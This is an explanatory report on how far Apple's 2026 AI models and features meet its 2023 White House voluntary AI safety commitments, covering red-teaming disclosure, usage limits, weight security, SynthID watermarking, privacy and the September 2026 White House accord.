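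Apple did not explain in its announcements what Google contributed. In its research post, Apple wrote that all the models "shared a common initial foundation", without saying whose. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none" and that Apple relies on none of the Gemini models Google deploys, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple could still have started from a Gemini model that Google does not deploy, or trained its models on Gemini's answers.

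In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) measured the larger on-device model without opening its files. The only link to Google he could measure was the tokenizer, which cuts text into units for the model. It has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models.

Google's share matters because the September 2023 scope clause depends on which company "produced" a model. If Apple produced these models, the clause almost certainly covers the main server model, AFM 3 Cloud, because Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7% of prompts and the 2025 server model's on 8.7%. Apple could argue that Google produced it, but Apple calls the models Apple Foundation Models, and Federighi's denial also weakens that argument.

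The July 2023 clause probably still doesn't cover Apple's language models. Apple compared its new models only with its own earlier ones, and nothing it published suggests they have overtaken the industry's best. But the image model, which makes photorealistic pictures, is very likely more powerful than DALL-E 2, the July text's benchmark for images.

The White House did not say how two companies that build a model together should divide the duties. Wang and colleagues recommend tying future commitments to a specific layer of the AI supply chain. Google signed the pledges in July 2023, so a sensible division would have Google test Gemini for dangerous abilities and protect its weights, while Apple takes responsibility for what it made with Google's help. Apple can't rely on Google's tests alone, because it trained its models further, which changes how they behave. Duties that depend on the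 finished product, such as labelling pictures and telling people what a feature is unsuitable for, fall to Apple.

### Less published about safety tests

Apple's 2025 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes how Apple tested the models and each feature before release. Automatic graders and people inside and outside the company judged the answers, and Apple compared its models with other companies'. Testers also red-teamed the features for risks particular to each language and region. The 2026 post covers the same subject in one short paragraph after a list of Apple's four principles.

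| | 2024 report | 2025 report | June 2026 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety taxonomy | 12 categories, 51 subcategories | 6 categories, 58 subcategories | Mentioned, no numbers |
| Red-teaming | By internal and external "crowds", plus automated attacks | By people, across features and regions | By people, with native speakers |
| Share of adversarial prompts on which the models broke Apple's policy | 6.3% (server), 7.5% (device) | None in the safety section | None |
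| Safety results for competing models | 13.6% to 51.3% | None in the safety section | None |

The missing results are a step backwards. Apple evidently had figures in 2025, since it wrote that it had made the comparisons. In 2026 it wrote only that its latest models "show significant progress" in following its principles, and promised a technical report "later this summer". Searches in December 2026 found no such report. In 2025, Apple had published the full report in July, a month after its first post.

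Apple would probably still miss the internal red-teaming point, which required tests for national security risks. The areas it named in 2025 were slurs and hate speech, controversial topics, and bias and stereotypes. These were only examples, so the full list may include weapons or hacking. The external red-teaming point is doubtful too. Apple consulted outside "legal, language, and cultural experts" to make its approach respectful of local contexts, but it did not say that they attacked the models.

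Apple's argument for testing less than a chatbot company is much weaker now that its models do more than edit text. Apple advertises that the new Siri can answer "questions about virtually any topic" and take action in apps. Another new feature signs in to websites and replaces the user's weak passwords.

The red-teaming pledge mentions the risks of connecting a model to other tools. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the model reading it. In 2025, Apple named prompt injection as a risk it was working to reduce. Its 2026 post introduced a model for "agentic tool use", meaning it carries out tasks with other software, but did not mention prompt injection. Apple may well have tested for it but hasn't shown the public that it did.

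Simon's measurements support one of Apple's claims. Apple wrote in both years that it uses guardrail models, which intercept harmful requests. On his Mac, Simon found two small safety models, each with 300 million parameters, in a process separate from the main one. Their names suggest that one screens text and the other images. He also found a reference to a list of forbidden output tokens in the system log. Wang and colleagues would not have counted outside measurements like these, but the measurements are some evidence that Apple does more than it documents.

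### Stated limits and unsuitable uses

Apple has become clearer about what its models are bad at. In June 2025, it let app developers build on its on-device model but told them the model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge" (Apple, 2025). According to Simon, the current developer guide lists three "capabilities to avoid": basic maths, code and logical reasoning. The same guide recommends the model for tasks such as summarising, classifying and refining text, creative writing and game dialogue.

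These statements should be enough for the points on limitations and appropriate uses. Inappropriate uses were the one easy point that only Apple missed in 2024. The pledge calls for "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and telling developers not to rely on a model for arithmetic fits those words reasonably well, although a list of weak skills is not a usage policy, which forbids harmful uses even when the model is good at them. A footnote to Apple's June 2026 announcement fits better. It warns against relying on two accessibility features, VoiceOver and Magnifier, in high-risk situations, for navigation, or for diagnosing or treating a medical condition. Apple Intelligence now powers both features' descriptions of images and surroundings. A strict scorer could object that the warning covers two features and not the model, so the point is likely but not certain.

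The pledge also requires a report on each significant new model, and Apple has fallen behind on this. Its June 2026 post gives quality results for most of the five models, but no results on safety or bias. The new synthetic voices, for example, scored 4.15 out of 5 for quality, up from 3.87. Simon notes that Apple has not published a model card, the standard summary of what a model is and how it performs, for the larger on-device model. He compiled one himself from Apple's statements, his own measurements, inferences and other people's work.

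### Reporting flaws and guarding the weights

Users of Image Playground, Apple's image-making app, can press "thumbs down" on a bad picture and add a comment, and developers can report problems through Apple's Feedback Assistant. Apple presented both in 2025 as part of its approach to responsible AI. Neither would satisfy the pledge on outside reporting, which calls for bounties, contests or prizes. Apple also says outside experts can verify the privacy of Private Cloud Compute "at any time", but this, like the 2024 bounty, concerns the servers and not the model's behaviour.

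Apple's 2026 post adds no evidence about insider threats or about which employees can access the model weights. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's cloud, so its security now depends partly on Google. Apple also sends the weights of its on-device models to its customers. Simon found the larger model's expert weights, which hold most of its parameters, in a 4.95 GB file on his Mac. He did not open it, partly because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. The pledge is about "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so it has little relevance to a file that Apple installs on people's computers.

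### Hidden watermarks from October 2026

Apple's biggest improvement is in labelling, where it scored zero in 2024. By September 2026, Apple (2026) was citing image metadata as one way for people to identify AI-made pictures. iMore's *Apple to follow TikTok lead on AI-generated content* reported that Federighi had promised such labels in June 2024.

In June 2026, Apple announced a new Image Playground that could make photorealistic images. This made labelling much more important, because Apple could no longer argue that its pictures were easy to tell from reality. In the same announcement, it promised that generated pictures, and photos adjusted with Apple Intelligence, would automatically carry a SynthID watermark. SynthID is a Google technology that hides a mark in the image that detectors can find but people can't see.

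Apple then narrowed the promise slightly. In September it told reporters that a later update would add the watermark to "most edited images, depending on which edits were applied", as MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) put it. The update, iOS 27.2, came out on 26 October, according to DoNews' *苹果 iOS 27.2 更新照片应用*. It marks Image Playground pictures and some AI-edited photos, according to Chawake's *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (2026). KBY Technologies' *iOS 27.2 Invisible AI Watermark in Photos*, which quotes Apple's support page, names two of the editing tools that add the mark: Clean Up, which removes objects, and Extend, which fills in new areas around a photo.

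If Apple included the new image generator in the first version of iOS 27, as it had said it would, people could make photorealistic pictures without the hidden mark until late October. That would not clearly breach the pledge, which lets a company release unmarked systems until it has developed its watermark.

The researchers divided this commitment into four points, and Apple's position differs on each:

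- **Pictures.** Apple would very probably earn this point now. The criterion calls for robust marking, and SynthID should survive later cropping, according to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026).
- **Audio.** Apple's SynthID announcements cover images only. Its new models also produce more natural speech, but the pledge exempts the default voices of AI assistants, which should cover most of what Siri says.
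- **A checking tool.** The iPhone has no function for reading the watermark, WinFuture reported, so people need a separate detector that supports SynthID. The pledge asks for a tool that determines whether the company's own system made an item. A detector would have to distinguish Apple's pictures from those of anyone else using SynthID to meet that wording fully.
- **Common standards.** Apple has now adopted a competitor's watermark. That is comparable to what earned Stability AI this point, although the criterion asks for work on a shared framework and Apple may only be a user of one.

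Apple has also begun certifying genuine photographs. On the iPhone 18 Pro, a new mode called Apple Reference Image records signed data from the camera's sensor. Private Cloud Compute turns the data into a reference picture that nobody can alter, which people can compare with a photo they have received or edited. Apple lets other companies' apps display these pictures. At launch, the feature was unavailable in China, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the EU could view reference images but not take them.

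The watermarking pledge concerns AI-made content, so it did not require Apple to offer Reference Image. But the fourth point is meant to help people tell what users made from what AI made, and the feature serves that purpose. 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* discussed it alongside the work of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which also lets viewers identify genuine photos. Apple's June announcement mentions SynthID but not the coalition.

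### Privacy, staff and public education

Apple had already earned the point for privacy, but its arrangement with Google was a harder test of that work. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported Apple's response the day after the announcement. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute neither stores personal data nor makes it accessible to anyone, and that the same guarantees hold on the machines in Google's cloud. It also says that it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions.

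Apple's public record on the rest of the seventh commitment has changed little. Apple still describes its principles for responsible AI but not the powers or budget of the team that applies them, details the researchers wanted to see. On public education, Apple published guidance in 2025 to help app designers use generative AI responsibly, but neither this guidance nor its developer academy is aimed at workers or the general public.

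### Whether the pledges still stand

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments. The commitments were separate from the order, which Biden issued after fifteen of the sixteen companies had signed, so its rescission did not release Apple from its pledge.

A law could still end the pledges, because the companies intended them to last only until regulations replaced them. The EU's AI Act is an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues cite it as the main contrast to voluntary approaches because it places binding requirements on companies. Yet the pledges came from an American administration and covered subjects ranging from insider threats to climate research. Even if a European law replaced the promise to label AI-made pictures, most of the other promises would remain, and it would still be unclear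 whether a foreign law counts.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump announced a new voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Every company except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments.

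The accord asks developers of frontier models to adopt four sets of practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Companies should have internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive fields such as biology and that block cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole effort. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Deutscher notes that the six had already adopted several of these practices.

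Like the earlier pledges, the accord carries no stated penalty. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", but that its scope and enforcement remained unclear that day. The accord goes further than the 2023 text by asking for auditors and board committees, but Deutscher's summary does not mention watermarks, bounties or public model reports. Because the accord is voluntary and not a regulation, it does not end the earlier pledges.

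Apple is not among the reported signatories. Neither Deutscher nor Scribner and colleagues explain why or mention whether the White House invited the company. Apple's absence breaks no promise, but it excludes the company from the regular meetings, which could have counted towards its pledge to share information about risks. Google, which helped build the models that Apple now uses, will attend.
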